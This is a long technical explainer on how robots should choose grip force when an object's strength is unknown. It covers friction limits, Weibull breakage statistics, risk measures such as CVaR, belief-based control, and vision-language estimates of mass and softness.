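# How Robots Should Scale Contact Force When an Object May Be Fragile

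## What hidden fragility is and why no fixed force is safe

A robot that handles everyday objects must choose how hard to press on each one, often without knowing beforehand how much force it can bear. For example, two ceramic cups may have the same shape and glaze and both weigh 300 g, but one has a crack on the inside of its wall, where the camera can't see it. If the robot lifts each cup between two fingers, a grip firm enough to hold the intact cup may break the cracked one.

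The second cup has hidden fragility, meaning a low breaking strength that the robot's sensors do not detect before contact. Factory robots rarely encounter it because engineers know each part in advance and tune the gripper to suit. In *Control Architecture for Safe Grasping of Fragile Objects*, Pavlic, Geier and colleagues (2026) point out that most grip control is still designed for specific, well-defined uses like these and transfers poorly to places where the objects vary.

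### Force, stiffness and strength

A force is a push or a pull, measured in newtons (N); a 100 g weight resting on a hand presses with about 1 N. Grip force here means how hard each of two opposed fingers presses on the object. Friction resists sliding between finger and object. A finger pressing with force F can hold a sideways load of up to μF, where μ is the coefficient of friction, and the object slips if the load exceeds that limit.

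Strength is the force at which an object breaks or permanently deforms, for a given grip and contact area. Stiffness is force per unit of deformation, in newtons per metre. A stiff object can be weak. *ManiPhysicsBench* (Park, In and colleagues, 2026) models the mechanics of ten objects in a robot's grip. Its eggshell material is nearly 100,000 times as stiff as its strawberry flesh, yet the egg is damaged at a typical 5.05 N per finger and the strawberry at 6.40 N. So a robot that feels a stiff response to a light squeeze has learned little about how much harder it can safely squeeze.

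Objects also differ in how they fail. A brittle object, such as a glass, breaks after very little deformation. A ductile one, such as an aluminium can, bends permanently before it tears, which gives a robot with force sensors some warning. Brittle objects also vary. When Wang, Kamat and Bhansali (2026) crushed eggshells and potato chips in a gripper in *SAFE*, the shells cracked progressively and the chips broke at once. Soft food bruises instead of cracking, and a thin-walled container dents or buckles, often at a force far below the one that would tear it.

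### The least force that holds the cup

The forces that hold an object without harming it form a range, the safe force window. Its lower edge follows from a short calculation. Each finger presses with force F, so friction at each contact can carry up to μF of the object's weight, and the two contacts together carry up to 2μF. The weight is mg, the mass times the acceleration of gravity (9.81 m/s²). The object stays put if 2μF is at least mg, which gives

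$$F \ge \frac{mg}{2\mu}$$

A 300 g cup weighs 2.94 N, so with μ = 0.4 the minimum grip force is 2.94 / 0.8, or about 3.7 N per finger.

The factor of 2 is worth checking when copying this formula, because some formulas give the force of one finger and others the total. *Tactile Sensing-based Secure and Gentle Grasping of Unknown Objects* (Han, 2026) gives the lower edge as the weight divided by the friction coefficient, without the 2, which would put the same cup at 7.4 N. If a builder mixes the two conventions, the robot will either drop the cup or squeeze it twice as hard as necessary.

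The robot cannot count on knowing m or μ. Park and colleagues set μ to 0.12 for an ice cube, and a cup that slippery would need about 12 N. Accelerating the original cup upward at 2 m/s² also adds a fifth to the load and raises the minimum force to 4.4 N.

Softness, by contrast, lowers the required force. Beveridge and Nayar (2026), in *How Firm Should a Grasp Be?*, add a second term to the friction, τA, where A is the contact area and τ is the shear strength of the interface, the sideways force that each unit of contact area can carry. A soft object flattens against the finger, which increases A. The drop in required force is largest for light, pliable objects. In their simulations, leaving the term out raised the average force error from 0.51 to 0.62 N per finger, though the uncertainty ranges overlap heavily. The simple formula without this term is good enough for planning a grasp on a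 hard cup.

### The force that does damage

The upper edge has no comparable formula, because it depends on the material, its flaws, the contact area and the object's history. The table gives modelled values for six of the objects that Park and colleagues studied. The damage forces are medians over many grasps.

| Object | Damage | Least force to lift (N per finger) | Median damage force (N per finger) |
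|---|---|---|---|
| Egg | Shell cracks | 0.43 | 5.05 |
| Walnut | Shell cracks | 0.10 | 63.5 |
| Boiled potato | Flesh deforms for good | 0.63 | 8.15 |
| Strawberry | Flesh deforms for good | 0.15 | 6.40 |
| Takeaway paper cup, empty | Wall dents | 0.57 | 3.20 |
| Plastic portion cup | Wall dents or collapses | 0.01 | 1.60 |

These numbers come from computer models built on published material tests, and nobody has yet confirmed them with a robot gripping real objects. The egg model has the best support because it predicted the breaking loads of half-eggshells in a laboratory test to within 8 to 21%.

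The egg also shows how much the damage force depends on the contact and on what counts as damage. When the sharp end of the shell was loaded, the modelled force needed to start a crack on the inner surface ranged from 1.7 to 6.3 N for loaded patches 0.2 to 1.0 mm in radius. Breaking the shell at the same spot took about 50 N. Park and colleagues use the first crack as their criterion because, under United States grading standards, an egg with even a hairline crack cannot be sold as grade AA, A or B. A robot making an omelette could reasonably use a looser criterion.

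Flaws can affect an object's strength more than its material does. In a brittle solid, the breaking stress is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the length of the worst crack, so a crack four times as long halves the strength. Suppose, for illustration, that the undamaged cup has flaws no longer than 0.05 mm and withstands 60 N at the fingers. A 5 mm crack is 100 times as long and lowers the limit to about 6 N. The cup needs 3.7 N to keep from slipping, which leaves a narrow but usable range of 3.7 to 6 N. A 20 mm crack lowers the limit to 3 N, so any grip strong enough to hold the cup would exceed it.

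No amount of force will work in that position, so the robot has to change its grip. A hand or tray under the base can carry the weight without relying on friction. Wider pads spread the load, and pads with twice the friction halve the minimum force needed to hold the cup. Beveridge and Nayar similarly point out that some grasps need large forces only because of where the gripper takes hold, as when it picks up a banana by one end. If none of these options is available, the robot should leave the cup alone or ask for help.

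An undamaged object can also need more grip force than it can withstand. The empty takeaway cup dents at a median of 3.2 N, but lifting 300 g of cup and coffee takes 3.7 N at a friction coefficient of μ = 0.4. At μ = 0.5 it takes 2.9 N, which leaves a narrow margin below the median denting force. Yet Pavlic and colleagues lifted a paper cup full of water with little deformation, using a three-finger hand with rubber-coated fingertips and force sensors. Their cup, contacts and load all differed from the modelled ones, and the water probably helped to support the wall. A damage force measured or modelled for one grip is a poor guide to another.

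### Why one setting cannot serve

Any fixed force will be too weak for some objects or too strong for others if the objects vary enough, as Wang and colleagues saw with fixed-force grips on a real gripper. A setting of 1 N would fall inside the typical window of all ten objects that Park and colleagues list, but those objects are light. The same force would drop the 300 g cup, which requires 3.7 N, more than the paper and portion cups typically bear. A gripper may also be unable to grip gently enough. The lowest force threshold on the industrial gripper that Pavlic and colleagues used is 15 N, which visibly damaged paper cups, plastic bottles and sponges.

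The force therefore has to depend on the object. If the robot could tell which object it had, it could look up the right force in a table.

### How fragility stays hidden

Sometimes a robot cannot tell by sight what an object is made of. *MIM-VLA* (2026) paired a real rock, lemon and bottle of banana milk with similar-looking soft replicas, and the robot had to squeeze both objects in a pair to tell them apart. Glass and clear plastic in a kitchen pose the same difficulty.

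Other damage lies beneath the surface. Beveridge and Nayar gripped apples with different forces and photographed them under patterned light, which revealed signs of bruising under the skin that the eye could not detect. A banana they gripped too hard showed its bruise a day later. Anyone who labels training data by inspecting the fruit straight after the grasp will therefore record it as undamaged. Beveridge and Nayar also note that the effects of careless handling add up over time, so an object may not survive a grip that it survived before.

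An object's contents affect how much grip it needs and may affect how much it can withstand. Objects that look alike can differ greatly in mass because of what they hold or how they are built inside (*Physical AI*, 2026). In one task from *OpenViTac* (2026), a set of robot tests that combine vision and touch, the robot has to pick out an empty can from full ones that look similar. A full can needs more grip than an empty one, and its contents may also help its wall withstand that grip.

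The robot's view may also be blocked. According to *Active Visual Perception* (2025), every viewpoint the robot can reach in clutter without a collision may leave the relevant surface out of sight, and some properties show only once the robot has moved or touched the object, which is itself physically risky. The fingers make this worse by covering the patch where a crack would start.

The hidden thing may also be a person: an arm under a blanket, or a child behind a curtain that the robot is pushing aside. The visible cloth tolerates almost any force but passes it on to the person, who can tolerate much less. Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks*, warn that both a brief spike at first contact and a sustained push can injure people, so limiting average force is not enough. For a person, the relevant threshold is pain or injury, which occurs well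 before anything breaks.

### Policies and how robots learn them

In many current robots, a learned policy chooses the force, either explicitly or by default. A policy maps what the robot senses to what it does next. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, write it as π(A | o), the probability the policy assigns to a short sequence of actions A given an observation o. The observation consists of camera images, an instruction and the robot's joint positions. The action for a gripper is often a target opening. The force then depends on how far the object keeps the fingers from that target, and no one has chosen it explicitly.

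Imitation learning trains the policy on demonstrations, usually recorded while a person steers the robot. Training makes the demonstrated actions as probable as possible under the policy, given the accompanying observations. The policy can learn only what the recordings contain. Park and colleagues note that standard datasets often reduce the gripper's action to "open" or "closed", which omits any care the demonstrator took over how firmly to close it.

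Reinforcement learning trains the policy by trial and error. After each action the robot receives a number, the reward, and training adjusts the policy to maximize the expected total, usually with later rewards counting for less; *RL²-VLA* (2026) gives the standard formula. If the reward depends only on whether the cup reaches the shelf, delivering a cracked cup earns as much as delivering an intact one. Common simulators make this worse by treating every object as perfectly rigid, so nothing in them can break.

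A vision-language-action model is a policy built on a large network already trained on images and text from the internet. Its developers train it further to output robot actions, mostly by imitation and more recently with some reinforcement learning. RT-2, from 2023, was the first. The appeal for handling fragile objects is that the network was trained on many sentences about eggs and wine glasses. But Kadam and Parsa report that most of these models take in only the current images, instruction and joint positions. Without touch sensing or memory, they can't take into account that a cup's wall gave slightly under the fingers a second ago. The word "cup" also doesn't distinguish a sound cup from a cracked one.

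### What a builder has to decide

The decisions arise in roughly this order, and the early ones constrain the later ones.

1. What is the highest force the robot may use on an object of unknown strength, given that too little force drops it and too much breaks it?
2. How far should the object's appearance and name move that limit before contact?
3. How stiff should the arm be when it touches, so that an error of a few millimetres in position does not turn into a large force?
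4. Which caps on speed, force and energy will hold even if the policy commands something dangerous?
5. What can the robot learn from a small first touch, and can it detect slip, yielding or cracking early enough to react?
6. If a policy chooses the actions, which forces and which kinds of damage should its training penalise?
7. What sensors and what data does the policy need in order to learn gentle contact at all?
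8. What tests would show that the finished robot is safe on objects, and around people, that it has not met before?

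## Setting a force limit when the object's strength is unknown

A force limit is the highest force the robot decides to use on an object, given what it believes about the object. The robot doesn't know the lower or upper bound of the cup's safe force window, so the limit depends on how likely the cup is to slip or break and how bad each outcome would be.

### The expected-cost rule

Let S be the cup's strength and N the least grip force that keeps it from slipping, both unknown. Let a break cost C_b and a slip cost C_s. A grip of force F then has the expected cost

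$$J(F) = C_b\,P(S < F) + C_s\,P(N > F)$$

and the robot should choose the F that makes J smallest. The first term grows with F and the second shrinks. At the best force, a little more grip would add as much expected breakage as it would save in expected slipping. F here is the peak force during the grasp. Zhang and colleagues would also bound how fast the force rises and its impulse, which is force accumulated over time.

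The cost of breaking an object and the cost of letting it slip must be in the same unit to be compared. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, argue for measuring costs in money. They imagine an agency that lets a robot work only after its owner has deposited enough to cover the damage it may do. Under this approach, a builder must put a price on a broken mug and on the few seconds lost when the robot detects a slip and starts again.

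In this example with invented numbers, 5% of the cups in a kitchen are thin, and the rest never break at any force the gripper can produce. About 1% of the thin cups break at 5 N, a third at 10 N and practically all at 20 N. Across all cups, 20% slip at 5 N, 3% at 10 N and 0.5% at 20 N. The penalty for a break is 100.

| Grip force | Chance of a break | Chance of a slip | Expected cost if a slip costs 1 | Expected cost if a slip costs 100 | The same, with 1% thin cups |
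|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 N | 0.06% | 20% | **0.26** | 20.1 | 20.0 |
| 10 N | 1.7% | 3% | 1.7 | **4.7** | 3.3 |
| 20 N | 5.0% | 0.5% | 5.0 | 5.5 | **1.5** |

Each of the three forces is best in one column, although the gripper and the physics of the cups stay the same. With 5% thin cups, 5 N is best when the loss from a slip is below about 9, 10 N is best between about 9 and 134, and 20 N is best above that.

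A slip does little harm if the robot detects it while the object is close to the table. A 300 g cup lands with about 0.015 joules of energy after falling 5 mm, compared with 2.9 joules after falling one metre. So the robot can lift the cup a few millimetres, check for slip, and put it down and tighten its grip if necessary. *Exp-Force* (2026) describes a slow version of this, used to measure the minimum force needed to lift each of 129 objects. The gripper started at 0.25 N, raised the object 5 cm over ten seconds, and closed by about 2 mm whenever it detected a slip. Wang and colleagues built a faster version, in which the gripper puts the object back after a slip and grips again with 1.2 times the previous motor current. If force is proportional to current, the final grip is at most a fifth stronger than the object needed, unless the first grip was already too strong.

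The slip cost of 1 omits the risk of breaking the cup when the robot squeezes harder after catching a slip. Suppose the robot increases its force from 5 to 10 to 20 N as needed, a cup's strength is unrelated to the force needed to hold it, and earlier squeezes do no harm. The robot will then break about 0.5% of all cups, and the expected cost rises from 0.26 to about 0.7. That is still lower than the expected cost of starting at 10 N, which is 1.8. Going to 20 N is harder to justify, because it adds a 3.4% chance of breaking a cup that has slipped at 10 N, or 3.4 in expected cost. If moving the cup is worth less than that, the robot should leave it where it is.

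### How strength varies from one object to the next

The break probabilities in the table come from a Weibull distribution, which engineers commonly use for brittle materials. ASTM, the American standards body, recommends it for the strength of glass, as *Incorporating invalid test results in glass fracture strength determination* notes. It gives the probability that an object breaks below force F as

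$$P(S < F) = 1 - e^{-(F/\lambda)^k}$$

The scale λ is the force by which 63% of the objects have broken. The higher the shape k, the less their strengths vary. The thin cups have λ = 12 N and k = 5, which gives a mean strength of 11 N and a standard deviation of 2.5 N. When the chance of a break is already small, halving the force divides it by about 2^k, which is 32 for these cups.

The distribution suits objects that fail at their worst flaw. According to *Probability Density Function Models for Float Glass under Mechanical Loading*, every glass surface has flaws too small to see, caused by manufacture, transport and use. Two glasses from the same box can therefore come to differ in strength over the years while still looking the same.

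The measured scatter in strength is moderate. *Strength Improvement of Glass Substrates by Using Surface Nanostructures* gives the Weibull shape parameter for three kinds of plain glass in bending. *Sea urchin waste as valuable alternative source of calcium* gives the mean and standard deviation of the force that broke eggshells when a machine squeezed the eggs at the equator. The other figures in the table are conversions that assume a Weibull distribution.

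| Object | Mean breaking force | Standard deviation as a share of the mean | Weibull shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eggs, hens in week 39 | 36–37 N | 13–15% | about 8–9 |
| Eggs, hens in week 52 | 32 N | 13–17% | about 7–9 |
| Fused silica | not comparable | about 14% | 8.2 |
| Aluminosilicate glass | not comparable | about 15% | 7.8 |
| Borosilicate glass | not comparable | about 17% | 6.8 |

A builder can start from the shapes in this table but should not use the forces, which are the forces needed to crush a shell in a test machine. In Park and colleagues' model, a gripper starts a crack at a far lower force, and the scatter in that force could differ too. The thin cups in the example have a shape of 5, so their strength varies more than that of anything in the table, which seems reasonable for cups that people have washed and knocked about for years.

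The egg data also show that a label may be little help in estimating an object's strength. Shells lost about 13% of their strength as the hens aged by 13 weeks, and the hen's age can't be determined by looking at the egg. *Quality and Processing Behavior of Egg White and Yolk* found no significant difference in breaking force between free-range and barn-laid eggs, which both averaged about 48 N.

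The exact shape matters less than the share of weak objects. If k is 3 or 8 instead of 5, the best of the three forces is still 5 N when slips do little harm and 10 N when they do a lot. But cutting the share of thin cups from 5% to 1% raised the best force from 10 to 20 N. A builder with limited time should find out how many of the objects belong to a weak group before measuring how much strength varies within it.

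### Choosing a prior without much data

The share of thin cups is part of the robot's prior, the probabilities it assigns to possible strengths before touching the cup. Images and words can change the probability that a particular cup is thin, but the robot needs a starting number. When drops have serious consequences, 10 N is the better limit if more than about 3.7% of cups are thin, and 20 N is better if fewer are.

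Suppose the builder thinks the share of thin cups is equally likely to be 1% or 5%. Expected loss rises linearly with that share, so for a single grasp only the average, 3%, matters, and the robot should use 20 N. A cautious builder might plan for 5% anyway and choose 10 N. That would reduce the expected loss by 0.8 per cup if the share is 5% but increase it by 1.8 if the share is 1%, an average increase of 0.5. If the builder still prefers 10 N, perhaps because broken glass could cut someone, then the penalty of 100 for a break was too low. It is better to raise that penalty openly than to plan around a pessimistic estimate of the share of thin cups.

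A conservative prior makes more sense when there is no data. Laplace's rule of succession, for example, starts by treating every share of thin cups from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After n sound cups and no thin ones, the estimated share is 1/(n + 2). The estimate starts at one half and reaches the 3.7% threshold after 25 sound cups, so the robot starts gently and uses more force as the evidence comes in.

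But someone has to know that those 25 cups were sound. Surviving a 5 N grip is almost no evidence of that, since about 99% of thin cups survive it too. One such grip lowers the probability that a cup is thin from 5% to 4.94%. So a gentle robot can work for years without breaking anything and still learn little about how strong the objects were or whether it could have gripped harder. To learn the share of weak cups, the builder has to load some cups until they break, or get the figure from someone who has.

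### Averages, quantiles, tails and the worst case

Many engineers distrust averages where safety is concerned. Majumdar and Pavone ask whether a passenger would be happy to hear that a driverless car does not crash on average. They also point out that a car whose only goal is never to crash would never leave the garage. Rules based on the bad end of the range of outcomes fall between these two extremes.

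The simplest rule uses a quantile called value at risk. At 10%, it is the smallest loss that the robot exceeds in no more than 10% of grasps. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at 10% is the average loss over the worst 10% of grasps. The worst case is the highest possible loss. These rules give very different results for the cups when 5% are thin and a slip causes little loss.

| Rule | 5 N | 10 N | 20 N | Choice |
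|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 0.26 | 1.7 | 5.0 | 5 N |
| Value at risk at 10% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 N or 20 N |
| CVaR at 10% | 1.6 | 17 | 50 | 5 N |
| Worst case | 100 | 100 | 100 | none |

Value at risk is the worst guide in the table. It rates 20 N, which breaks practically every thin cup, as better than 5 N, which breaks hardly any. Thin cups make up 5% of the total, so breaking all of them stays within the robot's 10% allowance, and value at risk doesn't measure how large the losses within that allowance are. Majumdar and Pavone construct a similar case in which value at risk favours an option with a 20% chance of losing ten billion over one that never loses more than 3.

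Setting the limit at a low quantile of strength has the same weakness. If the builder lets the robot break 1% of cups, the limit is 8.9 N when 5% are thin. When fewer than 1% are thin, there is no limit. But anyone can understand "no more than one break in a hundred", and a tester can check it by counting. Majumdar and Pavone accept this kind of limit for yes-or-no events such as collisions. It would suit a robot handling identical eggs, where every break is equally bad and the builder sets the allowed break rate well below the share of weak eggs.

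CVaR takes the size of the loss into account. It also equals the highest expected loss over a set of possible priors. *Risk-Aware Robotics* (Akella, Dixit and colleagues, 2024) sets out this equivalence for a wider family of risk measures. At the 10% level, the set contains every prior that makes no outcome more than ten times as likely as the original prior does. A robot that minimises CVaR is therefore hedging against thin cups being up to ten times as common as its builder believed.

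Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at 10%, the average loss over the worst 10% of outcomes, hedges against slips as well as breaks being ten times as common as estimated. When a drop is as bad as a break, these two corrections largely cancel, and CVaR at 10% ranks the three forces in the same order as expected loss. At 1%, all three forces score 100, so CVaR can't be used to choose between them. CVaR at 1% is also hard to estimate, because the worst 1% of 500 recorded grasps is only five grasps.

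A robot cannot set its force limit from the worst case alone, because a Weibull distribution of strengths has no minimum above zero. Any grip would break some possible cup, however improbable, so a robot that considered only the worst case would never touch anything.

Another common method adds a penalty for variance to the expected cost, but it can select the worse controller. Majumdar and Pavone compare a controller whose four equally likely costs are 1, 2, 3 and 4 with another whose costs are 2, 2, 3 and 4. The second controller's cost is never lower and sometimes higher, yet the variance penalty can make it rank better because its costs are less spread out.

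For replaceable household objects, minimizing expected cost is hard to beat if the costs assigned are realistic. The method accounts for rare breaks, and when the force limit it gives seems reckless, the cost assigned to breakage is usually too low. CVaR is worth the extra work when a few objects are worth far more than the rest, or when the prior is little better than a guess. For contact with a person, a builder should use a worst-case limit taken from pain or injury thresholds, because preventing dropped cups, however many, doesn't justify an injury.

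### Strength as a hidden state

So far the robot has chosen a force only once. In practice it squeezes, lifts and carries the object, and it learns something at each step. The standard mathematical model for such problems is the partially observed Markov decision process, in which each action may change the state of the world and the robot's observations reveal that state only in part. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action.

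For a cup, the hidden part of the state includes its strength, its mass, its friction and whether it already has a crack. The robot keeps a belief b, which assigns a probability to every possible state, and revises it after each observation by Bayes' rule. The lowest expected cost it can achieve from belief b is

$$V(b) = \min_a \big[\, C(b,a) + \mathbb{E}\,V(b') \,\big]$$

where a is an action, C(b, a) its expected immediate cost and b′ the belief after the next observation.

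A rule for choosing the force only once leaves out two reasons to start gently. First, breakage is irreversible, and while the robot can usually tighten a grip that is too light, it may break the object if it starts too firmly. Second, a light, one-second touch can be worthwhile because what the robot learns from it may change the force it uses afterwards.

Nobody solves this equation exactly for a real gripper, but parts of it can be computed in real time. Beveridge and Nayar maintain a probability distribution over an object's elasticity, mass and friction. They draw candidate sets of values from measurements of objects in the same class, such as peppers, and reweight them as the fingers close and lift. The controller then applies the average of the forces that the object would require under each set.

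In simulated grasps of 5,000 objects, this lifted 95% of them with an average of 0.21 N more force per finger than necessary. Applying 1.25 times the median force instead raised success to 99% and the average excess to 0.61 N. Using class averages without touch lifted 89%, and a constant 3 N lifted nearly all of them with an excess of 2.07 N. Raising success from 95% to 99% thus nearly tripled the excess force. That might be worthwhile for a potato but not for a peach, and the controller can't distinguish them because it estimates only the force an object needs, not the force it can bear.

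In their tests, giving the controller the wrong class prior lowered success only from 95% to 93%, which is within the uncertainty of the results. The controller can sense mass and friction by touch as soon as the object leaves the table, so it soon compensates for a wrong guess about them. But it often can't sense strength until damage begins, so an error in that part of the prior can persist until the object breaks. That part therefore deserves far more of the builder's attention.

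Risk measures can lead to inconsistent decisions in problems with several steps. Majumdar and Pavone show that a robot applying CVaR to the total cost of a plan may reject the plan at the start even though it would accept it in every situation that could arise one step later. For example, it might refuse to begin a lift that it would approve after the first squeeze, whatever the squeeze revealed. They propose applying the measure one step at a time, working backwards from the end, which removes the inconsistency but makes the resulting number harder to interpret.

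### How people hold things that might collapse

People face the same trade-off whenever they pick up a plastic cup. With sturdy objects, they leave a large margin of grip force. In *Open-Source Instrumented Object to Study Dexterous Object Manipulation*, volunteers moving an instrumented object back and forth gripped it with an average of 4.6 N more than the slip force. They often began a trial at 10 to 12 N and eased off to about 8 N, either because they had adjusted to the load or because their hands were tired.

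This margin depends on how much people know about the object. Hadjiosif's experiments showed that people make it proportional to the variability of the load, which keeps the chance of a slip about the same for familiar and unfamiliar objects (quoted in Medical Xpress, 2015). In the terms used above, people set their grip at a fixed quantile of the needed force.

Copying that rule into a robot would be risky because the robot would squeeze hardest when it had the least information about the object. Suppose the robot needs a 99% chance of holding the 300 g cup, which takes about 3.7 N. If the uncertainty about the needed force has a standard deviation of 0.5 N, the rule gives 4.9 N. If the standard deviation is 2 N, the rule gives 8.4 N, which would break the cracked cup from the previous section, whose limit was about 6 N. The rule accounts only for slip, so it raises the force when weight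 and friction are uncertain but ignores uncertainty about strength, which calls for a lighter grip.

People take fragility into account. In *Improving Fine Control of Grasping Force during Hand–Object Interactions*, volunteers who moved objects over an obstacle with their own hands used more force on heavier objects and less on fragile ones.

Researchers can measure how close a grip is to both slipping and crushing by using objects built to collapse above a set force. Healthy people aged 74 to 84 moved such an object more slowly and with lower acceleration than people aged 19 to 28, but still had smaller safety margins against both slipping and crushing. They also tended to accept a higher risk of dropping the object to lower the risk of crushing it. The researchers attributed the differences between the age groups to the physiology of ageing, so this preference is weak evidence for how a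 robot should weigh crushing against dropping.

Moving slowly is worth copying regardless, because a gentler lift removes most of the extra grip force that acceleration requires. This widens the range of safe grip forces by lowering the minimum needed to hold the object without changing the maximum it can withstand.

### Whether caution causes drops

A gripper with a fixed low force can hold an object too loosely and drop it, which can break it anyway. Wang and colleagues tested three controllers in 46 grasps each. The fixed low force broke nothing but dropped the 547 g water bottle and the soap bottles every time, and it succeeded in 71.7% of grasps. The fixed high force let nothing slip but broke every eggshell, and it succeeded in 60.9%. The third controller, which began gently and tightened its grip after a failed test lift, succeeded in 91.3%.

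That controller did worse than the firm grip on some heavy objects. It succeeded in three of four trials with each of the 277 g and 547 g water bottles, while the firm grip succeeded in all four. False alarms that made the robot give up count as failures, so the lower success rate may reflect caution as well as slipping. Four trials per bottle are too few to show how large the difference is. The delay is clearer, since the robot needed 13 test lifts before it had a secure hold on a glass beaker coated in soap.

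*More Than a Feeling* (2018) tests this more directly with a tea cup. The robot's model used vision and touch to predict whether a grasp would succeed. In 100 grasps, the robot aimed for the highest chance of success, and in another 100 it used the least force that kept the predicted success rate above 90%. The first policy succeeded 95 times with an average force of 20 N, and the second succeeded 94 times with an average of 10 N. With samples of this size, the true success rates could differ by up to about seven points. Even so, halving the force on this cup reduced success only slightly, because the robot could predict fairly well how much force it needed.

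The builder has to include refusal in the robot's list of actions and assign it a penalty. Without one, the robot will always leave the cup alone, since every grip has an expected penalty above zero. Suppose calling a person has a penalty of 2 on the scale of the example. The robot then lifts the cup when it can test its grip close to the table, where the expected penalty is about 0.7 including the retries. It calls for help when a slip would mean a real drop, because the lowest expected penalty for lifting is then 4.7. If the cup holds medicine that someone needs now, the penalty for refusal might be 50, and the robot should go ahead at 10 N.

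Akella and colleagues describe the same problem in a rescue robot, which may find no route through rubble if it accepts no risk. Standing still is also risky, because the delay harms the person waiting.

Some lifts allow no low-risk test, for instance when the robot takes a glass from a high shelf or from a person's hand. Instead of using a firmer grip, the builder can often place a second hand or a tray just below the glass to catch it after a few millimetres. This reduces the loss from 100 to about 1 if the glass slips. When 5% of the cups are thin, it lowers the best starting force from 10 N to 5 N.

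## Judging fragility from sight and language before contact

In the previous section's example, 5% of the cups in a kitchen were thin. Before touching a particular cup, the robot can usually make a better estimate than that, because a stoneware mug and a bone-china teacup look different. The robot recognises the object, guesses its material, and looks up or asks for properties such as mass, friction and stiffness. A vision-language model, a network that takes images and text and answers in text, can do all of this.

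Language models are fairly good at ranking objects by fragility. Xu (2026), in *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle*, asked GPT-4.1 which of two named objects was more fragile, and its answers agreed with human labels 81% of the time. But people assigned those labels by looking at pictures, without breaking any of the objects. Ranking a wine glass as more fragile than a mug also doesn't determine how much force the robot should apply to either.

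### From a guess to a grip force

Xie, Valentini and colleagues (2024), in *DeliGrasp*, built a system that turns such guesses into a force:

1. A person describes the object, for example as a "paper cup filled with water", and gives a verb, usually "pick". A depth camera finds the object and measures its width.
2. GPT-4 estimates the object's mass m, friction coefficient μ and stiffness k. For the full cup, it gave 250 g, 0.6 and 200 N/m.
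3. A second query turns these numbers into code. The target grip force is mg/2μ, or 2.0 N per finger for this cup.
4. The gripper closes in small steps, adding force in proportion to k, and stops when the measured force reaches the target.

Xie and colleagues, like *Exp-Force*, report the combined force of both fingers, so the forces given here are half of theirs. Changing the description to "empty paper cup" lowered the estimated mass to 10 g and the force to 0.12 N per finger. The real cups weighed 106 g and 3.6 g, so both mass estimates were more than double the actual masses.

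Using GPT-4's estimates, the robot tried to lift 12 objects ten times each, from a paper aeroplane to a 900 g bag of rice, and lifted them undamaged in 80% of trials. Closing the gripper to a fixed contact force succeeded in about 32%. Tightening the grip in response to slip succeeded in 55% at best, though the gripper's force sensing was much coarser than such controllers normally use. Of the 24 failures with GPT-4's estimates, three slightly damaged the object and the rest were slips, ten of them with the rice.

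This calculation doesn't estimate the object's strength. Mass and friction determine the lower limit of the safe force window, and stiffness only determines how fast the gripper approaches that limit. A raspberry usually survives because holding it takes so little force, but the gripper would squeeze a cracked cup as hard as a sound one.

The target also has no margin for acceleration, so the overestimated masses provided one. A fine-tuned model, prompted to compare each object with lighter and heavier ones, cut the average overestimate of mass from 2.5 times to 1.35 times, but success fell to 75%. That difference of six trials in 120 could be chance, but Xie and colleagues attribute extra slips with the noodles and the taco shell to lower force estimates. Better estimates clearly helped with unusual objects, raising success with a 306 g avocado from 20% to 100%. A builder should use the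 better estimate and add an explicit margin for acceleration.

A language model also lacks information about how well a particular gripper's fingers hold. *Exp-Force* supplies it from records of the minimum forces measured on its 129 objects, giving a vision-language model a photograph and the records of about seven objects that resemble the new one. In 150 grasps of 30 new objects, the force was suitable in 63% of grasps without these records and 87% with them.

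Without the examples, the model judged a champagne glass to be slippery and chose up to 3.5 N per finger, seven times what the glass needed, because the usual friction formula raises the force for slippery objects even when they might break. A force counted as excessive if it was more than three times the minimum, or more than 2 N per finger above it, whether or not anything broke. With the examples, excessive forces fell from 34% of grasps to 1.3%, while insufficient ones rose from 3% to 11.3%. Slip correction fixed every insufficient grasp.

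*PhysQuantAgent* (2026) also sets the initial grip from a mass estimated by a vision-language model. Like the other two systems, it does not provide the object's strength, so the builder has to determine it.

### SAVOR: correcting a visual guess by touch

*SAVOR* (2025) describes a robot that picks up food with a fork for people who can't feed themselves. The robot chooses a skill, such as skewering, scooping or cutting, rather than a force, but the problem is similar because a steak may be tender or tough and gets firmer as it cools.

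Before deployment, the robot tries its skills on various foods with a particular fork and records how often each skill works. At the table, GPT-4V rates each item's softness, moisture and viscosity from 1 to 5 using a picture, then chooses a skill based on these ratings and the fork's record. If the attempt fails, a second network, SAVOR-Net, re-estimates the ratings from the images, fork positions and forces recorded during the attempt. The robot keeps the new ratings only if the network's confidence is high enough. It can also apply what it learned to similar items on the same plate.

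The developers tested several versions on ten dishes containing 79 items, with up to three attempts per item.

| Version | Items picked up | Average success per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 87% | 52% |
| Touch without sight | 77% | 40% |
| Sight without touch | 66% | 27% |
| No record of what the fork can do | 76% | 39% |
| FLAIR, an earlier system that goes by food category | 73% | 38% |

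The version without touch often overestimated the softness of carrots, which looked like the strawberries and watermelon on the same plate. The version without sight confused tofu with nuts, because a fork that goes straight through tofu hits the plate, and the force then rises as quickly as it does against a nut.

The full system picked up 53% of items on the first attempt and 77% within two, largely because it learned from its failures. A robot can't safely learn this way with a wine glass, because a failed attempt may break it. The trials also counted any food that stayed on the fork for five seconds as a success, so they provide little evidence about whether the robot crushed the food.

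### What pictures and words leave out

Zeng, Kou and colleagues (2026), in *TouchBench*, tested how well four vision-language models judge properties that the camera can't see. They filmed people handling objects with the relevant property either visible or hidden, such as the liquid level in a clear or an opaque bottle. The models had to answer questions such as which of two bottles was fuller. The models averaged 66.4% on visible properties and 49.8% on hidden ones, where guessing would give 50%.

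For the hidden properties, the models chose the same clip again in only 32 to 49% of pairs when Zeng and colleagues swapped the order of the two clips. A builder can therefore catch many unfounded answers by asking in both orders. The models did better with a text summary of readings from a touch-sensing glove, scoring 68.7% without video. Adding video that didn't show the property lowered the score to 62.9%. These tests included no cracks or bruises, but a crack inside a cup's wall is as invisible to a camera as liquid in an opaque bottle.

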